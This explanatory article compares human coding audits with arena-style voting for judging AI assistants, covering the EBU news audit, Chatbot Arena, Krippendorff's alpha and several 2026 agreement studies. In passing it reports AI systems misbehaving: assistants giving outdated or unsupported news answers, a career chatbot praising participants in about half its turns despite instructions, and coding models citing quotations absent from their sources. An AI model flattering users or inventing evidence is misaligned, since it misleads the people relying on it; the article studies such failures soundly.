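# Human Coding and Arena Rankings in the Evaluation of AI Systems

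## Two ways for people to judge an AI system

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions in free text, and people can judge these answers in two ways. In human coding, which is unrelated to programming, trained people read a fixed sample of answers and follow written rules to assign each one to predefined categories. In an arena, anyone who visits a website can type in a question, read the answers of two unnamed systems and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Both methods produce numbers about the same products, but coding measures how often answers fall into each category, while an arena ranking reflects which systems voters prefer.

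In June 2025 Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, asked Microsoft's Copilot why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts were due to spend eight days in space but stayed for just over nine months after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Copilot answered that they were expected back in February 2025, but they had already returned by the time Suspilne asked.

Suspilne was taking part in an audit, a study that codes a fixed sample of a system's outputs to estimate how often a stated fault occurs. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the audit. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists rated answers from four assistants on accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion. For each, they chose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A companion document, the EBU's *News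 Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), classifies Copilot's answer as inaccurate chronology. The toolkit is much like a codebook, which defines each category for the coders and gives examples, but the EBU based it on faults the journalists had already found.

The coder records that the astronaut answer contains a factual error and how bad the error is. The EBU called a problem "significant" rather than "some" if it would have a material effect on that aspect of the answer. Deciding this takes some judgement, because one coder might see a slip about a month while another might think of the reader who comes away believing that two people are still in orbit.

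Suppose a visitor to an arena had asked the same question and voted for an answer that explains the malfunction clearly but gives the wrong month, over one that has the date right but rambles. The site keeps the prompt, the two answers and the vote as one battle, but the vote does not record the date error. The visitor may have noticed the error and chosen the clearer answer anyway. More probably the visitor missed it, since somebody who asks why astronauts got stuck may well not know when they landed, and the EBU's journalists reported that checking a single answer properly could take hours.

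AI systems still make errors of this kind. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff annotated the answers by hand and found outdated information presented as current. *Introducing NewsBench*, a post by the company Forum AI about its own test ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, reported that about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, and that these errors included wrong dates. It gave a market date shifted by one day as an example of an error users would probably miss.

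People are needed to judge free text because it has no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that introduced the first large arena, pointed out that it is very difficult to write one that judges the quality of an open-ended response. Software could check the astronauts' return date, but only if its author had foreseen that an answer would mention one. Another of the EBU's questions was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and the journalists had to decide whether the answer separated fact from opinion and gave enough context. Sourcing aside, they found significant problems in 40% of the answers. Language models can now do some of this judging, and they produce Forum AI's scores. People still set the standard, because the company adjusted the models until they matched the consensus of its human experts 86% of the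 time.

### Reliability and validity

Both methods are measurements, and it helps to treat them as such. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) complained that AI researchers often compare two systems on human-labelled data without reporting whether the data are precise enough to detect the difference between them. They observed that nobody measures the thickness of a page with a metre stick.

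Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement, with the same raters or different ones, gives the same result. A construct is the quality a measurement is meant to capture, such as accuracy or helpfulness. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct. Validity therefore depends on how the score is interpreted. For example, the same votes could be good evidence of what visitors like but poor evidence of which system is more factually accurate.

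A measurement can be reliable without being valid, and another answer from the EBU's audit shows how easily this could happen. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It cited a CBC article from 2023 and reported the article correctly, but Sweden had joined in 2024. Imagine a codebook that defined "accurate" as "matches the cited source". Every coder would pass this answer, and would pass it again next month. Agreement would be perfect and the code would be wrong. (The EBU's own definition avoids the trap, because it also asks whether the facts are true and up to date.)

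*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on the quality of human labelling and argues that research teams routinely mistake consistent labels for accurate ones. Teams rely on agreement between annotators, often expressed as a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, because it is easy to calculate, but annotators can all misread a concept in the same way. People can make a similar mistake with arenas. A ranking that stays the same month after month is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show what the voters were rewarding.

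### Rates and ranks

An audit produces an absolute rate, which is meaningful for a single system without comparing it to others. The EBU's journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of 2,709 answers, and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%. Rates can also be compared over time if the questions and rules stay roughly the same. Among answers that the BBC's own journalists rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, though the two rounds differed somewhat in method and in the versions of the assistants.

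The share of answers found to have issues depends on which issues are counted and, just as much, on which questions are asked. The EBU's 45% counts only significant issues and rises to 81% when lesser ones are included. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

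An arena ranks systems relative to one another. In Zheng and colleagues' first published table, the top model, Vicuna-13B, scored 1169 and the runner-up, Koala-13B, scored 1082. On the usual chess scale, a gap of 87 points means that the higher-rated side should win about 62% of the time. Adding 500 points to every score would not change that prediction. Only the gaps between scores matter, so an 87-point gap could separate two excellent systems or two terrible ones, and error rates cannot be calculated from the scores.

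The rates do not determine the rank either. Take two invented systems, one with errors in 10% of its answers and the other in 20%, and suppose the errors are independent. Neither answer has an error in 72% of battles, both do in 2%, and exactly one does in the remaining 26%. Suppose also, generously, that voters notice every error and always choose the answer without one when only one answer has an error. If they split evenly in the other battles, the more accurate system wins only 55% overall, although it makes half as many mistakes. If they instead prefer the other system's style and choose it in 60% of those battles, the more accurate system wins about 48% overall and ranks lower.

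Systems can be sorted by their error rates, though this order reflects only their faults. In the EBU's figures, the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind was 30% for Perplexity, 36% for ChatGPT, 37% for Copilot and 76% for Gemini. Gemini ranks last mostly because of sourcing, where 72% of its answers had a significant issue. On accuracy, all four assistants had rates between 18% and 22%, so a visitor who never opens a source might have had no reason to rank Gemini last.

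### Where the methods come from

Human coding grew out of content analysis in the social sciences. Researchers who wanted to quantify the content of newspapers or wartime propaganda defined categories, trained several readers to apply them and checked whether the readers agreed. AI research has only partly adopted this method. According to Harvey and colleagues, some annotation projects follow the social-science tradition, while others treat labelling as a fairly simple job for online crowdworkers.

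Arena rankings have different origins, in psychology and chess. Psychologists who study perception have long asked people which of two weights feels heavier or which of two sounds is louder, and in 1927 Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn many such choices into positions on a single scale. The Elo system, which raises or lowers a player's rating after each game, came from chess. It suits AI models imperfectly. Roland Daynauth, a computer scientist, remarks in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* that chess players improve and decline over a career, whereas a model stays the same between releases and can play many games at once.

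Chatbot Arena combined the two strands in the spring of 2023. The research group LMSYS opened the site and about a week later published a ranking of nine models based on 4,700 votes. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, came first, though voters saw the models' names only after voting. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) ranked 13 models, including GPT-4, based on 13,000 votes. That December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move from Elo ratings to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one strength score. The platform was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. It had evaluated more than 400 models by April 2025, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025).

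### What each method gives up

Audits are slower than arenas. The EBU's partners collected their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and the report came out in October. By then, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The audit also needed 271 professionals, while an arena uses volunteers, who bring their own questions and so widen its range without anybody planning it. But an audit can be broader in other ways. The EBU worked in 14 languages, though with only 30 core questions, while most of the prompts in Chatbot Arena's first week were in English.

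The audit is slow, but it gives evaluators more control. Each broadcaster put the same core questions to all four assistants, opened a new chat for each question and hid the assistants' names from the raters. An arena also hides the names and can pair the models at random, but the visitor chooses both the question and the standard of judgement. That may matter less than it seems, because *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper from the platform's creators, found good agreement between the crowd's votes and expert raters' votes. Coders also have a point of view. The EBU's raters worked for the broadcasters whose material the prompts told the assistants to use where possible, and other readers might care less about how an assistant credits its sources.

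Human coding can produce a finding such as "one answer in five has a serious accuracy problem", which anybody can act on, unlike an arena score of 1169. But a person choosing between dozens of assistants for everyday writing may reasonably want to know which one other people liked, and an audit of news answers will not show that.

### Using rankings without trusting them

Some people consult rankings even though they distrust them. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. According to the paper, all eight distrusted leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI models, but used them as rough guides. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". The three who worked on language processing were also under pressure from reviewers, who expected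 them to compare their methods with the top models.

The paradox is probably less universal than the paper suggests. In its tally of interview codes, six of the eight interviewees showed this sceptical use, and only three described using a leaderboard to narrow down their options. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, so some of the "use" can hardly have been habitual. Seven chose their models mainly on the advice of colleagues. One researcher did all the interviews and coding, deliberately without a check against a second coder, on the view that such coding is interpretation. The reliability of the counts is therefore unknown, and although they show that the pattern exists, they are weak evidence of how common it is.

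All eight participants preferred arenas to leaderboards built on fixed tests. One said that an arena uses real people's prompts, and several thought that companies could tune a model to a fixed test. Five also said that somebody might manipulate the votes in an arena. Seven wanted to see what each model costs, which was missing. Participants also asked for failure rates and measures of hallucination (facts that a model has made up), which a tally of preferences cannot supply.

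## How a human coding audit is carried out

The auditors first decide what to count, and much of the later work goes into making sure that different people count the same thing. They define the construct, choose prompts, collect the outputs under fixed conditions and write a codebook. After some training, the coders independently try the codebook on a pilot set. The auditors revise the codebook where the coders disagreed, then measure agreement as the coders code a fresh set. Finally, the auditors settle the remaining disagreements and report each rate with a margin of error.

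In their recent audit, the EBU and the BBC took great care over prompts, collection and training, but published no measure of agreement between their journalists. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a recent audit by a much smaller team, is the better guide to the pilot, the revision and the agreement check. It examined a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and talked young adults through four days of career planning. In an earlier randomised trial, people who used the chatbot had ended up less committed to their career plans than people who answered nearly the same questions in a written survey, and the audit investigated why.

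### Defining the construct

"Quality" is too vague to code, so the EBU divided it into separate criteria. Its journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the handling of opinion, and editorialisation. Editorialisation is wording the assistant adds that implies a view its source did not express. A separate question covered direct quotes, so a journalist who enjoyed an answer still had to record any invented quotation in it.

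The headline figures depend on how the auditors combined these questions. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems includes any answer that failed on general accuracy, quotes or both. The general accuracy question alone gives 17% (464 of 2,709 answers). The 31% with sourcing problems includes answers with claims that the cited source does not support and answers with no direct links, so it is not the share of answers with a misleading citation.

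Nepal and colleagues adapted most of their categories from research on counselling. They used the categories to check whether the chatbot had followed its system prompt, the standing instructions from its designers. One instruction was to ask "gently challenging" follow-up questions. The codebook defines a challenge as the chatbot raising a doubt that the participant has not raised. For example, the chatbot challenges a participant who is happy with a plan to take a course if it asks whether the plan is realistic. If the participant is already worried about the cost of the course, asking to hear more counts as a follow-up question, because the doubt came from the participant.

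### Choosing the prompts

The EBU began with a long list of questions that BBC audiences had typed into search engines and added its own data. It kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. Nobody chose questions for their difficulty or tried to trick the assistants. Eighteen of the 22 broadcasters translated the questions, and the other four asked them in English.

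This selection probably made the test easier in one respect. The EBU had 22 organisations to coordinate and had to choose the questions well in advance, so fewer of them were about developing stories, which assistants tend to struggle with. The rule about published coverage also favours big international stories, about which the assistants had plenty of material.

The wording may have had the opposite effect, because few ordinary users would ask an assistant to use one broadcaster's material. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. It might have found a better source if it had not been asked to use Radio France's material. The EBU observed that the request did not stop assistants from using other outlets, and its criteria did not penalise them for doing so, which limits the request's effect on the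 results. Even so, the sourcing rate is probably the EBU's least reliable guide to everyday use.

Auditors who code real conversations avoid this problem. Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns in the trial, from 185 participants and 687 sessions, so the user's side of each exchange came from a real participant. But they had less control. The trial ran twice, and between runs its designers both rewrote the system prompt and switched from students to a national online sample. Either change could explain a difference in how the chatbot behaved, so the auditors treat such differences as descriptive only.

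### Collecting the outputs

The 22 broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. Finland's Yle collected answers in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers. Each set covered 30 questions put to four assistants, for a possible total of 2,760 answers. Refusals, technical failures and absent journalists reduced the total to 2,709. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories, which brought the number of answers the journalists rated to 3,062.

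The broadcasters used the free version of each assistant with its default settings, because most people probably do the same. Many broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the collection period, so the assistants had better access to their journalism than usual. This makes sense for a study of how assistants handle the material, but everyday performance could be somewhat worse.

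These conditions control things that an open vote does not. Both models in an arena battle answer the same prompt, but the next pair gets a different one, perhaps in the middle of a long conversation. The assistants the EBU tested all got the same questions in new chats. Journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so an answer about an earthquake's death toll did not count as wrong if the toll rose before a journalist read it.

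The journalists were not shown the assistants' names, but those familiar with the products could sometimes have guessed them from the style of the answers. The broadcasters noticed that Copilot tended to give short answers, while ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote longer ones with more headings and lists.

### Writing the codebook and training the coders

Nepal and colleagues asked coders to rate how certain a participant sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, and used examples to define points on the scale. A vague remark about "maybe something with art" scores 1, choosing accounting if the classes go well scores 3, and plainly stating that one will apply to a nursing programme in January scores 5. Coders had to rate only the participant's words and ignore their general impression of the person.

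The codebook had twelve fields. Nine were yes/no codes for the chatbot's turns, such as whether it asked an open question, gave advice or praised the participant. One of these, the "closure move", marked turns in which the chatbot asked the participant to settle on a single goal or next step. The other three fields were a main category, a mark for personal insight and the certainty rating, all applied to the participant's turns.

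The EBU's guide was simpler in structure, with the same scale for every criterion. The central team supplied written and video briefings and, for each question, examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Research specialists had reviewed the wording. This preparation was needed because 271 journalists shared the work and each rated only about 11 answers on average. Coders who rate hundreds of items have time to settle into a consistent reading of the rules, but these journalists had to apply them consistently almost from the start.

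### Pilot coding and revision

Coders usually find the gaps in a codebook as soon as they use it. In the career chatbot audit, two coders first coded the same 40 turns, compared their results and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then independently coded 200 new turns, 100 from the chatbot and 100 from participants. Each turn came with the two before it, so that both coders saw the same context.

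The coders need a fresh set of turns because they have already argued over the first 40 and rewritten the rules to fit them. High agreement on those turns would show only that they remembered the discussion. The coders also have to work separately, because if they confer, they may agree only because one persuaded another.

A rule for coding borderline cases can change the final result substantially. Nepal and colleagues counted brief openers such as "Great" as validation, their term for praise, approval and reassurance. Under this rule, the chatbot validated participants in 51.7% of its turns in the larger study, although its designers had told it not to be overly agreeable. The coders noted that about 40% of the validation codes in their sample were for brief markers like these. Without them, the rate drops to roughly a third of turns. Both figures are defensible, so readers need the codebook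 to know which one an auditor has reported.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two coders code alike. Its weakness is that some agreement comes about by chance, and for a rare fault chance produces a great deal of it. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that the coders showed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

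α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for two coders and a yes/no code is the share of answers they code differently. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, which is the probability that two codes drawn at random, without replacement, from the two coders' pooled codes will differ. Alpha is 1 if the coders never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as such random pairs do, and negative if they disagree more often.

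Suppose two coders check 100 answers for a factual error. Both say "yes" to 40 answers, both say "no" to another 40, and they disagree about 20. Their 200 judgments are then half yeses and half noes, so the probability that two judgments drawn at random without replacement differ is 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199), or about 0.503. The observed disagreement is 0.20, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.503, or about 0.60.

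Now suppose the error is rare. Both coders say "yes" to two answers, both say "no" to 90, and they disagree about eight. Only 12 of the 200 slips are yeses, so two random slips will seldom differ. Expected disagreement is 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199), or about 0.113. Observed disagreement is 0.08, so alpha is about 0.29.

| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "yes" | 40 | 2 |
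| Both coders say "no" | 40 | 90 |
| Coders disagree | 20 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.503 | 0.113 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The second pair agree more often but have a much lower alpha, because chance alone would produce most of their agreement. Two people who said "no" 94% of the time without reading anything would agree about roughly 89% of the answers, so 92% is only a small improvement. Nearly all of the pair's agreement is on answers that neither of them flagged. Between them they flagged ten answers, and they agreed on only two of those, which is good reason to doubt that these codes can be used to find the faulty answers.

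Alpha is also unstable when a code is rare. If both coders in the second pair had said "yes" to two of the eight disputed answers, their alpha would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. The same change would have raised the first pair's alpha only from 0.60 to 0.64. The counts are therefore worth publishing alongside the coefficient.

Many researchers use the thresholds Krippendorff proposed for alpha. Values above 0.800 count as reliable, values between 0.667 and 0.800 support tentative conclusions, and anything lower is insufficient. Neither of the invented pairs would pass. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (Hila and Hauser, 2025) uses these thresholds and compares ChatGPT's codes with existing human codes for US Supreme Court cases. The best method matched the human code 77.5% of the time, with an alpha of 0.746. That is less raw agreement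 than either invented pair had, but there were 21 categories, and chance seldom produces a match among so many.

Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing data. On an ordered scale, it can give less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. On the EBU's scale, for example, a disagreement between "some issues" and "significant issues" would count less than one between "no issues" and "significant issues".

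### Agreement in the chatbot audit

Nepal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The two measures are very close when there are two coders who use a category about equally often. They also reported a version of kappa adjusted for rare codes, which readers can use to calculate the raw agreement on each yes/no code.

| Field | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
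|---|---|---|
| Open question | 96% | 0.90 |
| Closed question | 92% | 0.82 |
| Closure move | 92% | 0.80 |
| Certainty (1 to 5, weighted) | – | 0.79 |
| Participant category | – | 0.77 |
| Managing the task | 87% | 0.74 |
| Restating or synthesising | 89% | 0.72 |
| Validation | 86% | 0.72 |
| Several questions at once | 87% | 0.72 |
| Advice | 96% | 0.65 |
| Insight | 88% | 0.54 |
| Challenge | 93% | 0.34 |

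The challenge code closely resembles the rare fault in the invented example. The coders agreed on 93 turns out of 100, more than for validation, but kappa was 0.34, compared with 0.72 for validation. Challenge and insight were the two rarest codes, and Nepal and colleagues argue that kappa is unfairly low for rare codes, which is why they added the adjusted version. This is partly right, but they also describe the line between a challenge and a follow-up question as the hardest judgement in the codebook, so some of the low score probably reflects real confusion.

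They describe the ten fields at 0.65 or above as showing substantial agreement, a common reading of kappa. Under Krippendorff's stricter thresholds for alpha, nine fields would support at least tentative conclusions, and only the two kinds of question would be clearly reliable.

How much this matters depends on the conclusion. After the human check, language models applied the codebook to all the conversations and found a challenge in 1.2% of the chatbot's turns in the larger study. The finding that the chatbot hardly ever challenged anyone is fairly safe, because the two human coders had agreed that there was no challenge in about nine turns out of ten. A claim about which participants were challenged would be much less reliable.

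The audit's most interesting result is that participants who received more closure moves reported more career doubt at the end of the study. The code for closure moves was more reliable, with a kappa of 0.80. The trial randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the survey, but not to different amounts of pressure to decide. Hesitant people may have prompted the chatbot to make more closure moves, and reliable coding cannot rule this out. Nepal and colleagues therefore offer pressure as the most likely explanation, not a proven cause.

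### Did the journalists agree?

The EBU published no alpha, kappa or percentage agreement for its 271 journalists, so the reliability of its ratings is unknown. The variation across its 23 sets of answers provides some indirect evidence. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and for accuracy alone it ranged from 8% to 40%. With about 120 answers in each set, chance would typically move a rate of 45% by up to nine percentage points either way, which is much less than the actual spread.

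Part of the difference between organisations may be real, since the assistants could be worse in some languages or with some broadcasters' websites. The EBU listed these possibilities and added that differences in how organisations applied the scale probably contributed too. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reported significant issues in 53% of answers to the German broadcaster's questions, compared with 37% for the BBC. Both broadcasters asked their questions in English, so language can't explain the gap. The gap doesn't prove that DW's journalists were stricter either, because the two sets of prompts requested different sources and the BBC's figure includes some questions of its own.

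If the four broadcasters that worked in English had all rated the same 100 answers, the EBU could have calculated alpha and estimated how much of the spread came from the raters. Comparisons between assistants are safer than comparisons between broadcasters, because each broadcaster rated all four assistants, so a strict newsroom would have marked all of them down.

### Settling disagreements

Even good coders disagree on some items, and an audit usually needs one final code per item. The coders can discuss each disagreement until they agree, or a third person can decide. Either way, the agreement figure should come from the coders' original codes. Nepal and colleagues needed an answer key for testing language models, so they instead kept only the items on which both coders agreed and averaged the two certainty ratings. This made the key cleaner but left out the hardest cases.

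The EBU relied on review by project teams at each broadcaster, who checked every significant issue to see whether the journalist had given clear evidence and chosen the right category. They compared similar cases, went back to the original journalist or the central team where necessary, and sent the data on for a second central check. This guards well against wrongly recorded faults, but it is less good at finding faults that a journalist missed, because the teams concentrated on answers already marked. If the review biased the 45% figure, it probably made it too low.

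### Reporting rates with intervals

A rate from a sample needs an interval to show how far chance might have moved it. If the answers are independent, a 95% interval for a rate p from n answers is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 20 out of 100 answers have a fault, the interval is 12% to 28%. The formula is unreliable for rare faults. With two faulty answers out of 100, its lower limit is below zero. The Wilson interval works better here and gives 0.6% to 7%.

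The EBU gave no confidence intervals. The simple formula gives an interval of 43% to 47% for its 45% figure, but this is too narrow because answers to the same question or from the same newsroom tend to resemble each other. The spread between the 23 sets suggests a standard deviation of around ten percentage points. If each set counts as a single observation, the interval widens to about 40% to 50%. That is still precise enough for the EBU's main conclusion, since a true figure of 41% or 49% should lead to much the same view of AI news answers.

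Confidence intervals matter more for the comparison over time. The BBC's two rounds covered 362 and 237 answers. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the interval for that drop is roughly 6 to 22 points, so chance in the sample is an unlikely explanation. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval for that drop includes zero. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, so the overall improvement is, if anything, more impressive than it looks, though the questions also changed.

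### From collection to publication

According to the EBU's toolkit, the journalists analysed the answers in June and July 2025. The results came out on 22 October, 19 weeks after the last answer. Some of that delay was due to the method, because a single answer could take hours to check and there were two rounds of review. The EBU acknowledged that it would have to rely less on journalists' time to repeat the exercise regularly.

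In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared by July 2026. That month the EBU took part in an AI governance event in Geneva. The trade publication Advanced Television's report on the event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cited the October 2025 figures of 45%, 31% and 20%, which were based on answers that were by then 13 months old.

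## What agreement between coders does not show

Written rules and agreement checks are the main reason to trust an audit's figures more than a visitor's vote. But high agreement shows only that the coders applied the rules in the same way. In several studies from 2026, researchers examined the problems that high agreement can hide. Their findings weaken the case for treating coding as the standard, though less than some of the titles suggest.

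### Agreeing and being wrong together

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models apply the same 72-item codebook to messages that school educators had sent to an AI platform. A message could receive several codes, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". To measure agreement, the team divided the number of codes that both coders gave a message by the number that at least one of them gave it. The people averaged 0.52 with one another and the models averaged 0.30 with the people, which would usually be taken to mean that the models coded worse.

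The team then showed pairs of code sets to an expert with a doctorate in education and teaching experience, who did not know which sets came from people. Of the 855 pairs, 555 set a person against a model. The expert chose a winner in 515 of these and preferred the person's codes in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%), a difference well within chance. The models differed much more from one another:

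| Model | Share of decided comparisons won against people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 49–69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% | 48–68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 39–59% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 30–50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 28–47% |

Liu's team also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley–Terry model, the method that arenas use. Claude Opus came first, but it would be expected to win only about 52% of comparisons with the best human coder. GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash ranked above the other two human coders.

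For some codes, the expert tended to side with the models even though the human coders had agreed with one another fairly often by this codebook's standards. For example, when only the model had applied the code for developing English language arts skills, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time, compared with 30% when only the person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that two coders can reliably agree while both apply a code too rarely.

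The evidence for this is fairly thin. The expert chose between whole sets of codes, so the verdict on any single code is indirect, and half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs. Agreement between the human coders on the language arts code was 0.48, so when one coder applied it, the other did so only about half the time. The 30% figure also suggests that the human coders sometimes used the code where it did not belong, a different fault from using it too rarely. For other codes, the expert strongly favoured the human coders. The expert endorsed "Tiered Scaffolding", which covers support adapted to students' levels, in 86% of disputed human uses and 27% of disputed model uses.

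A single expert checked the coders' work through paired comparisons, the same format that arenas use. Nobody repeated the comparisons, so their reliability is unknown. The expert may also have preferred fuller sets of codes. GPT-4o, which did badly, left 41% of messages without any code, whereas the human coders left 2%. Such a preference can't fully explain the results, because the expert often rejected codes that the models had added. The team accepts that another expert might have sided with the human coders, and claims only to have shown that agreement and quality can diverge.

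That modest claim is convincing, partly because it is easy to see how coders could come to share a mistake. The coders in the education study went through three rounds of calibration together, and this training can spread a mistake as easily as it removes one. An auditor can guard against this by asking an outsider to check some of the items the coders agreed on, as well as the disputed ones.

### Agreement after adjudication

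An agreement figure can also rise without any coder changing their mind. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 language models in scripted conversations where a user keeps pressing for something the model should not give. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and in another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Coders recorded whether the model held its position or gave in, and used 17 other codes to describe how it responded, such as by naming the user's feelings or warning of the consequences.

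Parikh and two student assistants, who had about 45 minutes of training, separately coded the models' manner in 50 conversations. Their alpha was 0.46, below Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions. Parikh then used one set of written rules to review all three people's codes where they differed from those of six language models. Parikh accepted 113 marks and ruled out 73, and alpha rose to 0.79.

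Agreement rose after one of the three people corrected everybody's codes, not because they had discussed the conversations and come to see them the same way. Parikh says the rise largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were. Of the 113 accepted marks, 112 had been proposed by at least three of the six models, so the corrected codes may also have moved towards the models' reading.

Even so, the corrections may have made the codes better. Parikh corrected the first set before the second person began, and that person never saw the models' codes. On the two codes with the most additions, the corrections raised Parikh's agreement with this person from a kappa of 0.33 to 0.83 for naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 for warnings. The most likely explanation is that Parikh had missed many examples the first time. These two codes are favourable cases, but they suggest that adjudication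 can correct real oversights.

The 0.46 is therefore the guide to how well another team might agree after similar training with the same codebook, while the 0.79 measures only the consistency of the final data. Readers can see this problem because Parikh reports both figures.

### Judgements that coders cannot repeat

Coders cannot settle some questions even when they all read the same instruction. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited what an AI companion called Lita told its users about itself. They had built Lita and run it for a month with nine colleagues. Lita wrote notes about how it was changing, and the software was supposed to merge a new note with an older one that made much the same point, but a bug kept it from ever doing so.

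To estimate how many notes a working version would have merged, the researchers asked a language model whether, given one note, there was any point in storing another. Two members of the team separately answered the identical question for 100 pairs. They agreed on 58 pairs, with a kappa of 0.02. One coder marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but only nine pairs were on both lists, about as many as if they had chosen at random. Agreement was hardly better on a stricter question, whether both notes recorded the same specific realisation, with a kappa of 0.08.

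The coders' disagreement greatly affected the result. Based on the language model's answers, the software would have merged 25.5% of the notes. When Ikeda and Ishikawa corrected for the model's errors, the estimate was 37.5% using the pairs on which both coders agreed, but 52.2% or 63.0% using one coder's answers or the other's. An audit with only one coder would have produced a single estimate, with no sign that it depended on who did the coding.

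The problem may lie more in the instruction than in the construct. The two people used wording from the model's prompt, and the team tried no alternative. "Any point in storing" a note seems to leave the coder to decide what the notes are for. A pilot round and a revised codebook might have settled that. In the same audit, a second coder with a one-paragraph definition sorted seven statements about Lita into the same two groups as the first author had, giving a kappa of 1.0, though seven items make a very small test.

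Using better-qualified coders does not always produce agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated language models' responses about mental health. Their alpha was −0.203, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict. In such cases, Caban advises concluding that the construct needs a better definition, rather than lowering the agreement threshold. The best defence of coding here is that a second coder and an agreement statistic can reveal that a question has no stable answer.

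### Evaluations that report no agreement

That defence works only if researchers measure agreement and publish it. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 (47%) reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance.

Caban checked this count by giving all 55 papers to three language models from different companies. Alpha among Caban and the three models was 0.834 for which statistic each paper reported. It was only 0.549 for the broader finding that about 80% of the papers used such statistics wrongly, incompletely or not at all, and the four raters' estimates of that share ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban therefore bases the argument on the 26 papers and treats the 80% as an expert estimate.

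In the reliability check, 8% to 10% of the quotations the language models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers they were coding, so the four raters could in principle have agreed on wrong codes. This is less of a concern for the count of 26, because a paper either prints a statistic or doesn't, and Caban lists the code for every paper so that readers can check.

The 47% is a poor estimate of how common the omission is, because Caban picked papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, not to form a representative sample. Some of the 26 papers also had no raters who could disagree. SWE-bench, for example, tests AI-written software by running it, so the same code should get the same result each time. The omission is not limited to coding. The *Chatbot Arena* paper is among the 26, even though it compares the crowd's votes with experts' votes.

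Researchers who report no agreement figure have skipped a step of the method. They can fix this with little work by having a second person code part of the sample. Until they do, readers can't assume that expert ratings, including the EBU's, are reliable.

### Cost and sample size

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, calls human coding "expensive, slow, and difficult to scale". The documented expense and time vary widely with the material. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), one pass by a professional over 10,000 translated segments costs about $48,920, compared with about $1,720 for an automated system. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, each comparison took experts more than an hour on average.

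Careful reading by qualified people costs money whether they code pieces of work or rank them, as the GDPval experts did. An arena is cheap because its voters are unpaid and may check as little as they like.

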